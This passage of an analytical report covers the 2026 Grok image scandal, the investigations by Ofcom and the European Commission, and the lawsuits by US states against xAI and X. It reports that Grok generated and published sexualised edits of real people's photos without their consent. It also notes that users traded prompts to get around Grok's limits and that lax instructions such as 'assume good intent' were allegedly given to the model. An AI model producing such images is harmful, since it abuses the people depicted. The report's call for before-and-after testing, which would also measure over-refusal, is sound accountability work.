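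An outside tester could have measured both errors at modest cost by sending Grok the same few hundred requests before and after each change. Half would have been forbidden and half harmless but similar, such as adding a winter coat instead of removing a jacket. Consenting adults could have supplied the photographs. Repeating the set every week would have shown whether a new rule reduced violations, made Grok refuse more harmless requests, or both.

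### Whom X and xAI hold responsible

In January, X held that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content are responsible for it. Its safety account said they would face the same consequences as people who upload such content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). CNN reports that Musk said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that he knew of no naked images of minors that it had made. CCDH's figures do not disprove his statement about minors, because they include children in swimwear, but his claim that Grok refuses to produce illegal content is much harder to reconcile with what it posted.

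xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, repeated the argument in November 2026. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes its statement that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. The company said it takes action against accounts, notifies the police, and wants people who attempt to create such material "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

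Users bear some of the blame, since Grok would not have altered these photographs without a request. But xAI controlled both whether Grok complied and whether its account published the result. Punishment comes after the picture is public, so it has the same weakness as late removal, and no police force could investigate even a tenth of three million images. The threat of punishment might deter some people, but it did not deter enough of them in early January to keep the number of images down.

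Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for a woman suing xAI over images of herself, took the opposite view. She told CNN that the company was a public nuisance and "a not reasonably safe product". On that account, the fault lies more in the tool's design than in any one user's conduct.

If the problem is a few bad users, the operator should invest in reports, suspensions and cooperation with the police, but if it is the product, the operator should filter output before publication. The speed of the surge favours the second view, because suspending users one by one will not solve the problem when a tool goes from about 35,000 images a day to 490,000, with perhaps half of them sexualised.

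### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom explains that the law it enforces requires platforms both to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material and to minimise how long such content stays up. X could therefore have removed every image quickly and still have broken the duty to take preventive steps.

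The law applies to X because people there see each other's posts, but it generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes privately without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can share them. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's data protection regulator, which could go further, opened its own investigation that day into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had built in appropriate safeguards.

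Ofcom also announced its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's October update does not include the results.

That update, published on October 14, contains no finding on Grok's images. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a flaw it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed the flaw, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The News International says that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok at the same time, but Ofcom's case page mentions only the fix to the age checks. A separate agreement on how fast X reviews reports of hate and terrorist content does not cover Grok's images.

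In the EU, the Digital Services Act puts even more weight on what a platform does beforehand. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (January 26, 2026) announced a case about whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. One issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's features. An official told reporters that X's measures so far had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

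Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports, gives a reason to expect difficulty for X. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered the risk under control. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is correct, the team could hardly have tested a new image editor thoroughly before millions used it. X could reply that its own moderators also worked on safety, so xAI's team was only part of the effort.

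In early December 2026, Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as open. Eleven months after the images appeared, neither regulator has decided whether X broke the law. The EU's ban on nudification tools now also applies, but it took effect too late to cover this episode.

### The lawsuits in the United States

American plaintiffs sued within weeks. A class action filed in California on January 23 accused xAI of failing to implement safeguards, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Baltimore sued in March, arguing that xAI had broken the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

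Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 on similar grounds. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) says the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from sexualising people without their consent. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX, which owns both, of knowingly leaving out obviously necessary safeguards.

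According to Rankin, Virginia's complaint alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits. If the first allegation is true, the failures of July and December both involved a few lines of instructions that affected every output. That would strengthen the argument for testing changes to a bot's instructions before they go live.

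The state also says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", and that X's announcement of the January 14 rule was misleading because people could still make the images in Grok's app and on its website. In its first claim, the state overlooks the fall in the number of images. The second is consistent with what Conger and colleagues found at the time. But both states rely heavily on press reports, so their complaints add little independent evidence, and no court has tested the claims.

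Virginia wants a court order against further violations, the profits from the alleged ones and $2,500 for each wilful violation. The Attorney General of Virginia (2026) says X misled millions of Virginians about the safety of their data and images. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $2.5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million account holders, but $7,500 if it counted three misleading announcements.

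Because these are consumer protection cases, the states could win by proving that the companies misdescribed their safeguards. A court might then never decide whether xAI had to filter images before Grok posted them. Under this theory, an operator that promised nothing would be in a stronger position than one that promised a filter and built a poor one. That would give operators a reason to promise nothing, even though the law is meant to protect people.

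The cases could still produce the missing evidence. If they go ahead, the states can demand internal records, including those that show when xAI learned of the images, how long each one stayed up, how many people saw it, and which requests Grok refused after each change. The parties could then use a random sample of those refusals to estimate, for the first time, how many harmless pictures the paywall and the content rule had stopped.
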